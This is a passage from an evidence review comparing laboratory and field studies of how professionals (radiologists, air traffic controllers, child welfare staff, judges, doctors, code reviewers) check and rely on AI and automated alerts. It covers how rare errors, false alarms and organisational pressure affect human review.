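The *Reply to Henry and East* attributes the remaining difference in cancers to unmeasured differences between patients. The cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, so doctors would be unlikely to miss them with or without AI. This defence is plausible, but if matching failed to make the two groups comparable, changes in the patients could also have hidden a decline in the doctors' unaided performance.

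Budzyń and colleagues also raised the possibility that AI looks useful in randomised trials partly because the same doctors, having lost skill through using it, do worse in the examinations without it. A study of American veterans' hospitals, described in GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, largely avoids this problem because the comparison hospitals had not received the AI devices. Across more than 334,000 colonoscopies, adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 hospitals that received AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 that didn't. The difference between the two changes, 4.9 percentage points, is hard to attribute to doctors losing skill through using AI.

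Those hospitals kept the AI available, so the results don't show how their doctors would now perform without it. A quarter of the 124 doctors who answered a survey worried about relying on it too much, and a hospital that leaves its AI on every day can't tell whether that worry is justified. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling periods of routine work or simulation with the system switched off.

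## Professionals tested in the laboratory and observed at work

The most direct test of external validity is to study the same professionals in the laboratory and at work, ideally on the same cases. Researchers have come closest to this with radiologists who screen for breast cancer. Some of these studies involved no AI decisions, but looking for a rare cancer is similar to checking a good AI system for a rare mistake.

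Screening for breast cancer starts with an X-ray called a mammogram. A radiologist either clears the woman or recalls her for more tests. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that radiologists catch, and specificity is the share of healthy women they clear.

### The same mammograms read twice

In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), Gur and colleagues asked nine experienced radiologists to re-read mammograms from their own clinical work, mixed with others they had not seen before. Both sets were enriched. The researchers compared the radiologists' recall decisions in the laboratory with their original decisions in the clinic. On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic (p = 0.035), and their performance varied less from one radiologist to another. The laboratory results alone would have led to underestimating these radiologists and exaggerating the differences between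 them.

Radiologists may have performed worse in the laboratory because their decisions there did not affect patients. In the clinic, a missed cancer could be fatal and a needless recall would frighten the woman. The enriched test set does not easily explain worse performance overall. Radiologists who expect many cancers may recall women they would normally clear, but that should raise sensitivity as well as lower specificity.

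The way researchers find their cases can also make radiologists look more accurate in the clinic than in the laboratory. Suppose a radiologist has a 70% chance of catching each of 100 difficult cancers whenever she reads them. She catches 70 in the clinic, and 10 of the 30 she missed come to light later. A researcher who collects the 80 known cancers will find that she caught 88% of them in the clinic. When she rereads those 80 in the laboratory, she will catch about 70%, although her ability has not changed. This could explain some of the difference in any study that compares new readings with old clinical decisions.

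The testing location probably matters little. *Radiologist Self-training* compared 325 readings of test sets at workshops with 237 at radiologists' own workplaces and found no significant overall difference in performance. The radiologists at work still knew that they were reading test cases, so the comparison does not show whether they would perform differently with real patients.

Tests also remove information that professionals normally use. In *Ecological Validity Missing in AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Research*, Turchi, Mikhaylova and colleagues (2025) asked ten dental specialists to diagnose mouth lesions from images with help from an AI. One senior clinician told them, "We don't actually work this way," and described seeing the patient and considering age, smoking and braces. Participants also said they would use the AI mainly for difficult cases, not for one case after another.

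Turchi and colleagues suggest that rapid, uninterrupted sequences of cases may themselves produce over-reliance, but their participants relied little on the AI. On the judge-advisor scale from 0 to 1, they weighted its advice at 0.10 with an ordinary interface and 0.14 with one designed to make them think harder. With ten participants, that difference could easily be chance, and the interviews are more informative than the scores.

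### Known cancers in ordinary clinical work

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, avoided the problem with old clinical decisions by collecting new readings in both settings. They chose 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, gave them invented names and patient numbers, and added them to the screening work of a large American hospital over nine months. Fourteen radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a test case. Each mammogram went to whichever radiologist was reading at the time, and the researchers intervened only if someone tried to file an abnormal report.

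The extra cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, so cancer remained rare. Nine months after the last extra case, six of the radiologists read all 100 extra cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, where half of the cases had cancer.

| | At work, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women recalled | 20% | 27% |

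All 15 of the cancers missed at work were visible enough for at least one of the six radiologists to find in the laboratory, and all six found seven of them. With only 50 cancers, the true miss rate at work could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 44%, but even 19% is well above 12%. The difference in recalls of healthy women was not statistically significant.

People also miss rare targets in simpler tasks. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment in which participants searched pictures for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when targets appeared in 50% of pictures, 16% when they appeared in 10%, and 30% when they appeared in 1%. When targets are rare, people need stronger evidence before they report one, and they stop searching sooner.

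Evans and colleagues call this response adaptive in most of life, since someone who thinks she has seen a flying saucer is probably mistaken. It is more dangerous in screening, where a miss does much more harm than a false alarm.

Rarity may not explain the whole difference. Signal detection theory, a standard model of such judgements, distinguishes between how well a person can tell cancer from healthy tissue and how much evidence she requires before reporting cancer. If the radiologists had only been more reluctant to report cancer at work, then under this model they would have recalled about 10% of the healthy women there, not 20%. Haste, interruptions or tiredness may also have made them less accurate, although 50 healthy women are too few to be sure.

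The two studies therefore disagree about where radiologists perform better. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain their result, because people should try harder when they believe a patient is real. This argument is convincing. If the consequences for patients did improve performance in Gur and colleagues' clinic, the rarity of cancer in the other hospital must have reduced performance by more than those consequences improved it. The hidden test cases are better evidence on missed cancers specifically, because the researchers knew the right answer before anyone at the hospital read them.

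### Checking an AI that is rarely wrong

The same effect should appear when people check an AI's work. Suppose half of the AI's outputs in a test are wrong, and a reviewer performs like the radiologists in the laboratory, querying 88% of the wrong outputs and 27% of the correct ones. In 1,000 cases, she would raise 575 queries, 440 of them about real errors.

At work, the AI is wrong in one case in 1,000. If she keeps the same habits, she will raise about 270 queries per 1,000 cases, and only about one in 310 will find an error. Neither she nor her employer is likely to tolerate that for long. Suppose she becomes more selective, until she queries only 2% of the correct outputs. If her ability to tell right from wrong is unchanged, signal detection theory implies that she will catch about 40% of the errors.

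| | Test, half wrong | Work, same habits | Work, fewer queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs queried | 27% | 27% | 2% |
| Errors caught | 88% | 88% | 40% |
| Queries per 1,000 cases | 575 | 271 | 20 |
| Queries that find an error | 3 in 4 | 1 in 310 | 1 in 50 |

A manager who relied on the test would expect the reviewer to miss 12% of errors, but she misses 60%. In 100,000 real cases, that is about 60 undetected errors instead of 12. That is still far fewer than would get through if errors were as common as in the test, but the test overstates how much protection the reviewer provides.

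The 2% figure is an assumption, and reviewers would catch more errors if their employer tolerated more queries. But a safety case often depends on the share of errors that human review will catch, and an enriched test set makes this share look high.

### Computer-aided detection of breast cancer

Computer-aided detection (CAD), an early form of assistance for radiologists, marked suspicious areas on a mammogram so that the radiologist would look at them again. Experiments suggested that it would help. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003) gave 19 radiologists mammograms from 120 women, of whom 31 had cancers that earlier screening had not caught. The marks raised the share of cancers the radiologists identified from 32.2% to 42.1%, and 17 of the 19 improved.

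However, the marks also raised the share of healthy women whom radiologists recalled from 16.9% to 23.9%. If 1,000 women were screened and five had cancer, the two increases would lead to about 70 extra recalls and, on average, half an extra cancer found. Even this estimate favours the software, because the experiment used only cancers that radiologists had already missed once, which left more room for improvement.

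Radiologists may also learn to dismiss the software's marks if many of them are false. In the experiment, the software correctly marked 16 of the 31 cancers but also marked 73 of the 89 healthy women, or about five healthy women for every correctly marked cancer. At the same rates, if four in every 1,000 women screened had cancer, the software would mark about 400 healthy women for every correctly marked cancer. A radiologist who took every mark seriously would work very slowly.

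Large studies of CAD in practice were disappointing. Fenton and colleagues (2007) compared American screening centres before and after some of them adopted CAD. Specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about a fifth, but the cancer detection rate did not increase significantly. In *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* (2008), Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues acknowledged the debate over whether CAD was effective but still expected it to become increasingly important.

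Lehman and colleagues (2015) then studied 323,973 women screened between 2003 and 2009. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* gives the results:

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |

Neither study assigned women to CAD at random, so differences between hospitals or patients could have hidden a small benefit. But a benefit as large as the one in the experiment should have been visible among more than 300,000 women. CAD marks were also available for the mammograms that Evans and colleagues hid in radiologists' ordinary work, but the radiologists still missed 30% of the cancers.

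The experiment correctly showed that radiologists respond to marks, but it couldn't show how they would respond after seeing thousands of false ones, or whether detecting more cancers would justify the extra recalls.

### Randomised trials of AI-supported screening

Newer systems learn to recognise cancer from large collections of mammograms, and the evidence for them is much better. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The AI also marked suspicious findings. It therefore had standing permission to decide how much human review each mammogram received, but not to clear a woman without any.

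Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the trial's main result, which concerned interval cancers. These are cancers found after a woman has been cleared and before her next screening, or within two years of her last one. The detection and workload figures below come from an earlier analysis, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises.

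| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% fewer readings to do, and sensitivity rose significantly. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI if it did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the AI narrowly met this standard.

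Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but was followed by only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have appeared more than two years later, and some might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary treatment, so it can't show the net benefit of the additional detection.

These results are compatible with experiments in which deliberately wrong advice made radiologists much less accurate, because the trial measured the combined effect of the AI's right and wrong output. Sorting the mammograms by risk may also have reduced the number of cancers missed because of their rarity, since radiologists reading a high-risk group have good reason to expect cancer. By the same reasoning, they may find it harder to stay alert when reading the low-risk group, where cancers are even rarer than usual and no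 second radiologist checks.

In early 2026, MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening with published results, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) combined it with two prospective studies in which the same women's mammograms could be read with and without AI. On average, AI raised detection by 13%, but the confidence interval ran from a 17% fall to a 55% rise. In five non-randomised studies, the increase was 22%, with a narrower interval of 8% to 37%.

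The largest of the five covered 463,094 women in Germany. *Application of ultrasound in combination with other methods in gynecological disease* reports that detection was 17.6% higher among the 260,739 screened with AI. Ciurescu and colleagues warn that non-randomised studies can show larger gains simply because the groups differ, and they treat MASAI as more reliable.

They also analysed 14 studies of how accurate AI systems were on their own. Accuracy varied greatly between studies, but was much the same with enriched test sets as with ordinary series of patients. This makes sense, because software with a fixed threshold scores each mammogram the same way however many cancers came before it, while a radiologist's expectations change. Fourteen studies are too few to rule out a modest difference, but the rare-event effect seems mainly to affect the people checking the AI.

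Software can behave differently at work for other reasons. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The AI caught 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist, over a follow-up of 39 months. When the researchers ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without affecting patients' care, its scores were distributed differently and they had to reset the threshold for flagging a mammogram. With the old threshold, the system would have behaved differently than it did in the test.

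More evidence from ordinary practice will come from a £10 million trial that England launched in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. That shortage might also lead hospitals to rely on AI more heavily than a trial protocol allows.

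### False alarms in air traffic control

Laboratory results can also make professionals look worse than they are. Air traffic controllers work with conflict alerts, which warn that two aircraft are about to come closer than the rules allow. The software has to warn early, so it often warns about aircraft that would have turned away anyway.

Laboratory research predicted that such false alarms would do harm. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) describes how people respond less to an alarm as false alarms become more common, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect, and trust the alarm's silence less as it misses more problems. Both reactions are reasonable up to a point, but someone who has learned to ignore false alarms may also ignore a true one.

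In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) used records of 495 real alerts to examine whether false alerts made controllers less responsive to true ones. The alerts came from five facilities, according to a conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009). Of these alerts, 45% were false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58% across the facilities. Controllers responded to fewer alerts at facilities with more false ones, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that they ignored more true alerts or responded later.

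A low response rate can therefore be misleading. Controllers who respond to every true alert and no false ones will respond to 72% of alerts where 28% are false, and to 42% where 58% are false. The second group looks less attentive but has made no mistakes. Experimenters can avoid this misreading by counting responses to true alerts separately, but a company that tracks only how often its staff act on an AI's warnings could mistake correct behaviour for inattention.

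Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They were already watching the traffic, so they could usually judge the situation for themselves. When a conflict was harder to visualise, they relied more on the alerts. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the alerting software needed no substantial change, except perhaps to help with those difficult conflicts.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's own researchers had drawn the opposite conclusion from similar behaviour. In *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) examined recordings of 607 conflict alerts from facilities across the country. Controllers did not respond to 62% of alerts at centres handling aircraft between airports, or to 44% at facilities handling approaches and departures. When they did respond to an aircraft, 67% of the time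 they had done so before the alert.

From these figures, Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that between 81% and 87% of conflict alerts were nuisances, meaning that they gave controllers no useful information. The higher figure is the sum of the 62% without a response and 67% of the remaining 38%. Nuisance alerts are a broader category than Wickens and colleagues' false alerts, because they include correct warnings about conflicts that a controller was already resolving.

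Allendoerfer and colleagues argued that so many nuisance alerts would desensitise controllers and that reducing them should be a top priority. They based this on research from other fields, including a study in which anaesthetists responded to only 3.4% of operating-room alarms. Their own data did not show the effect. None of the 1,573 conflict alerts in their wider sample led to an operational error, the official term for letting aircraft get too close, and they acknowledged that they had not measured how nuisance alerts affected performance.

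Accidents were a stronger reason for concern. The agency had commissioned the study after a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna in early 2006, in which controllers seemed not to have noticed an alert or responded to it properly. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American accidents, had found similar failures in 11 investigations between 2002 and 2006. During an earlier investigation, it emerged that someone had muffled an alarm speaker with paper and masking tape.

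The study by Wickens and colleagues and the accident investigations are easier to reconcile than the recommendations suggest. About 270 of the alerts in the study were true. If false alarms caused controllers to ignore one true alert in 300, a sample of that size would have about a 40% chance of containing no such case. The study is therefore good evidence against a large cry-wolf effect, but it can't exclude a smaller one that causes an occasional accident. The accident investigations start from cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often controllers deal with alerts properly.

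False alarms may also do more damage when true alarms are very rare. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* examined 315 alerts in West African airspace over 11 months, of which 313 were false. A controller there could go months without seeing a true alert. The reassuring results from American centres, where more than half of the alerts were true, are therefore weak evidence of how that controller would respond.

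### Which way laboratory results err

Radiologists seemed better at finding cancer in laboratory studies than they were in ordinary work, and CAD seemed more useful. Controllers appeared more vulnerable to false alarms in the laboratory than they were at work. Part of the difference comes from how often problems occur. Experiments in which errors are common tend to overstate how reliably people will catch them in practice, and the overstatement should be greatest for the best AI systems, because their errors are the rarest.

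How far a bad alert misleads professionals also depends on what else they can see. An air traffic controller can check an alert against the radar picture, and soon learns whether two aircraft came too close. Experiments that give participants little besides an alarm are therefore likely to overstate how far a bad one will mislead experienced staff. Other information offers less protection when people cannot tell what an alert means, as with the cockpit alerts in the 737 MAX accidents. A radiologist has the mammogram, but may not learn of a missed cancer for two years, if ever, so she has little chance to discover that she has become too reluctant to recall patients.

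Many uses of AI combine the two conditions. A pharmacist who checks AI prescription renewals may know the patient, which helps her spot a mistake that no test case would reveal. But she will also see very few mistakes, and may never hear about those she misses. A test that left out her knowledge of patients would underestimate her ability to catch mistakes, while making mistakes common would overestimate it. If a test did both, nobody could tell from its results alone which effect was larger.

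Evans and colleagues suggest finding out by making hidden test cases a routine part of quality control. A pharmacy could put a few known errors into the ordinary queue, block them from reaching patients, and count how many its staff catch. The errors would have to stay rare, so a useful count would take months.

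## Field studies of decisions made under organisational pressure

A pharmacist who notices a doubtful prescription renewal from an AI system still has to decide whether to reject it, and her employer puts pressure on that decision in ways that few experiments reproduce. Rejecting it may mean phoning the doctor while a queue forms and a manager counts renewals per hour. She may also have to write down her reasons or get a supervisor's agreement. If she approves a bad renewal, she can say she followed the system, but she has no such defence if she rejects a good one and the patient runs out of tablets.

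The longer a rejection takes, the more likely an error must seem before she acts. Suppose she is willing to spend 50 minutes to prevent one wrong renewal. If a rejection takes one minute, it is worthwhile whenever she thinks the chance of an error is above 2% (0.02 × 50 = 1). If it takes 20 minutes of forms and waiting for a signature, the chance has to be above 40%, even though she may trust the system equally in both cases. In most laboratory experiments, disagreeing with the AI takes one click.

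Some employers don't let staff refuse to use an AI system. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI coding tools. Employees in that position can still decide how carefully to check the output.

### The Allegheny child welfare hotline

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines what call workers at a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did when a system they used on the job showed them wrong scores. The workers decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect.

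Since August 2016, software has given most reports a score from 1 to 20. One statistical model estimates the chance that the authorities will remove a child from home, and another estimates the chance of a further report. The worker sees the highest score that either model gives to any child in the case. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the software flags the case, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

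The county later discovered that the software had miscalculated some of the scores because queries to its databases had sometimes wrongly returned zeros. Staff therefore saw some incorrect scores. Deliberately showing them wrong scores in an experiment would have been unethical. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen and done up to the end of 2017.

| Cases | Share investigated |
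|---|---|
| All cases with a flag | 66% |
| Cases with a flag shown in error | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Other cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15 | About 30% |

Staff followed wrong flags less often than right ones, and they investigated many families whose displayed scores were too low. Cases that deserved a flag had about the same chance of an investigation whatever score staff saw, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. Outside the highest band, they investigated those cases about as often as cases where the same score was correct.

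The finding about wrong flags is weaker than it looks. A longer paper by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, had only 41 cases with a flag shown in error. If the 57% comes from a similar number of cases, its margin of error is roughly 15 percentage points either way, so the gap between 57% and 66% could easily be chance.

The longer paper also compared these 41 cases with similar ones with correct scores and no flag. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high for the wrongly flagged cases, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services for the family. Neither result met the paper's strict threshold for statistical significance, but together they hint that staff made commission errors by following wrong flags too often, though they may have resisted these flags more than correct ones.

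The evidence that staff avoided omission errors is stronger. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county offered services to more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. But the fault replaced real records with zeros, so it probably affected families with longer records more. A worker who read the records and never looked at the score would also have investigated more of these families.

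Staff paid some attention to the tool. After it arrived, they investigated 71% of the cases that deserved a flag, up from 58%, while the share of all cases they investigated stayed at about 45%. Oddly, the rate was just as high for cases where the fault had hidden the flag. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the tool may have made staff pay more attention to family history in general.

Conditions in Allegheny also made errors easier to catch. Most errors were mild, and only 10% of cases were off by more than five points. Staff could open the underlying records and see what the software had missed, and many had learned to do the job before the tool existed. A pharmacist who sees only an AI's summary of a patient's history would be much less likely to notice that something was missing.

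### Overrides when managers are counting

Several years later, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed nine call workers and four supervisors at the same hotline. Staff knew that an analytics team discussed the number of overrides at monthly meetings. Nobody knew of an official limit, but several felt they had crossed an unspoken one in some months. One said, "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

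Some workers admitted that they occasionally agreed with the score against their own judgement. One had said that the score never changed her recommendation, but the researchers watched her switch to recommending an investigation because the score was high, though not high enough to trigger the approval rule.

Staff who overrode a flag also had to write an explanation. The designers had hoped this would make staff reflect and help improve the tool. Staff found it tedious and said any replies they got mostly explained why the score was right. Some had stopped giving feedback, and workers believed they disagreed with the tool less often than before.

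The thirteen accounts show that people can follow a system they distrust, so the share of recommendations that staff accept is a poor measure of trust. They also suggest that the study of the faulty scores, which covered only the tool's first 17 months, may overstate how independent staff remained. The accounts can't show how often staff gave in, because they come from only thirteen people.

Staff also faced the opposite pressure, to avoid unnecessary investigations. Each one made more work for a colleague, and caseworkers complained to supervisors about investigations that seemed pointless. One call worker estimated that always following the tool would require at least 50% more caseworkers. An experiment in which participants answer only for their own score does not reproduce this pressure from colleagues.

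Another American county introduced a similar score without an approval rule. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial there, covering 4,681 observations, in which teams of about five child protection workers could consult the score for some families but not for others. The teams were free to ignore the score, but they looked at it in at least 73% of the decisions where they could.

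Access to the score reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21%. The teams did not investigate more families overall, or more of the families with high scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score instead prompted them to think harder about how the new allegation fitted the family's history. Grimon and Mills also estimated the effect of requiring teams to investigate every family above a set score, and concluded that the teams probably did better with discretion.

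That estimate depends on modelling, and the trial did not compare agencies with and without an approval rule. The two counties also differed in other ways, such as their use of group discussion. An agency could settle the question by requiring approval for a random selection of high-scoring cases.

Staff rely on some scores more than others, even when no rule tells them to. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Caseworkers disregarded middling scores but paid attention to very high or low ones, a difference that a single average for reliance would hide. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm gave too much weight to the past.

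### Risk scores in courts

Some American courts use similar scores to predict whether a defendant will miss a hearing or be rearrested if released before trial. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) tested how workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk respond to such scores. They predicted less accurately than the algorithm even when they could see its predictions, and they could not judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's. The scores also led them to predict higher risk for black defendants and lower risk for white ones. In a follow-up, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen tried several ways of presenting the algorithm. People did not rely on it more when it performed better, whichever presentation they saw.

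Researchers have also studied what judges did after courts introduced scores. Fogliato and colleagues, citing work by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac among others, report that the large falls in jail populations that policy simulations predicted have rarely happened. The main explanation is that judges vary widely in how far they follow the scores. An average from an online experiment could not have revealed this, because the result in a courtroom depends on the judge.

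The experiments' finding about race held up better in the field. Stevenson's earlier work linked judges' uneven use of the recommendations to a wider gap between black and white defendants. Alex Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found two causes. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for black defendants than for white ones. So scores can increase racial disparities in judges' decisions as well as in those of online workers, although an experiment where everyone works alone from the same screen has no equivalent of the differences between counties.

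The same disparity did not appear in Allegheny. Staff investigated 68% of cases involving black children before the tool was introduced and 62% afterwards. The rates for other cases were 59% and 53%, so the gap was nine percentage points both times. Fogliato and colleagues also found no sign that staff followed the scores differently by race. A racial disparity in an experiment is therefore a good reason to look for one in a deployment, but not enough to predict one.

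*The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021) points out that online workers in such studies are not experts and make predictions rather than decisions. The second difference probably matters more. A judge may agree that a defendant has a 10% chance of rearrest and still refuse release, because the public will hear about a released defendant who commits a violent crime but will never learn that a jailed one would have behaved well. Judges who face elections have even more reason to worry about this. Online workers paid for accurate predictions have no similar reason to fear one kind of error more than the other.

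### Drug alerts in hospitals

Hospital software that warns about dangerous prescriptions seems to produce opposite results in the laboratory and at work. In the experiment by Lyell and colleagues, medical students relied too much on the software's alerts, making omission and commission errors. In hospitals, doctors dismiss most alerts. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues' 2006 review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found override rates between 49% and 96%.

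Both results can be true. As with the air traffic controllers, ignoring most alerts can be correct if most are false. Suppose a doctor rightly dismisses 92 of 100 alerts and acts on the other eight. Five other prescriptions are dangerous but trigger no alert. If she assumes that prescriptions without alerts are safe, she misses all five, and her override rate is still 92%. A hospital that looked only at overrides might conclude that its doctors trusted the software too little, even though the harm came from relying on it to flag every dangerous prescription.

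The effort needed to disagree with the software also differs between settings. A doctor can usually dismiss an alert in seconds, and a busy one has a strong reason to, whereas a call worker in Allegheny had to write an explanation and get a supervisor's approval. The medical students saw only a few alerts and had no patients waiting. They therefore probably made more commission errors, in which they obeyed false alerts, than hospital doctors would, and the experiment could not measure how often a tired doctor dismisses a true alert. The students' omission errors seem more likely to carry over to hospitals, since a prescription without an alert gives a busy doctor no reason to stop.

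### Accountability and blame in the laboratory

Experimenters can recreate some organisational pressure by making participants answer for their decisions. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students showed less automation bias when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. However, in the 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, holding airline pilots accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful. Accountability imposed by experimenters may affect professionals less because they already answer for their work.

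Accountability can also make people use advice as protection from blame. In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch asked 143 managers in German-speaking countries to forecast sales of walking frames. Every manager received the same poor forecast, supposedly from either a marketing expert or an AI, and could adjust it. Managers whose final forecast was wrong by more than 10% had to write a justification, but in half of the experimental groups they were exempt if they had left the adviser's forecast unchanged.

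| Adviser | Average adjustment without the way out | Average adjustment with it |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing expert | 5.05% | 2.76% |
| AI | 5.18% | 5.99% |

Managers corrected a human adviser's bad forecast less when relying on it could protect them from blame, but on average they did not do this with an AI's forecast. Aschauer and colleagues suggest that managers doubt whether a boss would accept that an AI was to blame. In support of this, among managers who could protect themselves this way, those who felt comfortable interacting with AI adjusted its forecast less (4.48%, compared with 6.85% for the others).

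The difference between the human and the AI narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059). The researchers also excluded managers who failed questions about the instructions, which reduced the sample from 225 to 87 managers without the way out and 56 with it. If the groups started at similar sizes, more people failed when the rules included the way out, and those who remained may have been unusually attentive. The threat was also mild, since a justification needed only 200 characters.

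Real organisations can settle whether an AI will take the blame. In Allegheny, workers had to explain themselves only when they went against a flag. Aschauer and colleagues cite earlier research in which forecasters made fewer and smaller adjustments to forecasts when they had to explain them in writing. They also mention a study closer to handover, in which people who expected to justify their travel arrangements preferred to let a software agent decide.

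Whether having to justify a figure makes people rely more on an algorithm seems to depend on what they expect their audience to accept. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, asked members of the public to estimate the value of a house, either to decide whether to sell it or to report the figure on a loan application. When people had no information about the algorithm's accuracy, they relied on its estimate more if they had to report the figure, apparently because an algorithm seems objective. A high but imperfect accuracy rate made people rely more on a human adviser in both situations, but did less to increase reliance on the algorithm when they had to report the figure.

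An employer who wants staff to check an AI should therefore be careful about what it holds them accountable for, because having to justify every disagreement gives them a reason to agree. Asking them to explain a sample of their approvals as well would make agreeing less safe for them, but it would take more time.

### A company that ordered its output doubled

The study by He and colleagues shows how an organisation's demand for much more output can affect checking. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before merging it into the product. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

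The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The total number of pull requests more than tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
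| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Only silent human approval | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 by April 2026. The number with no human review rose from about 11 to 99, a ninefold increase. Reviewers were doing more work than before but could not keep up, as the number of pull requests with a written comment rose only from about 39 to 65.

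Reviewers do not seem to have trusted AI code more than human code. Among changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to receive a human review and attracted about 9% more comments. An experiment measuring programmers' trust in AI code could therefore have found healthy scepticism but missed the decline in checking, which resulted from the volume of work and the company's decision to automate reviews. Near the end of the period, the company also began approving some changes automatically. The organisation granted this standing permission, unlike the growing use of automatic approval among experienced users of coding agents, which individuals can choose for themselves.

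The effect of the order itself is less clear, because the researchers studied only one company and could not observe what would have happened without the order. Output barely changed when the officer announced it, but rose as each developer started using AI and then used it more. Reviewers might have fallen behind anyway once AI made code so easy to write. Still, the target counted merged changes and gave no credit for careful review.

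Some of the same changes have appeared at other organisations, which may not have had such a target. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed pull requests from 224 organisations. The share of changes reviewed by a human held steady at about 80% for changes with no detectable AI use, and was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the rest. Some of that fall could come from longer code rather than less attention, because three comments on a change amount to half as many per line if the change is twice as long.

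### What the revert rate shows

As human review decreased at the company, the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier change, usually because it caused a problem) fell slightly. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. If a large share of the unreviewed changes had immediately broken the product, developers would have had to undo many of them.

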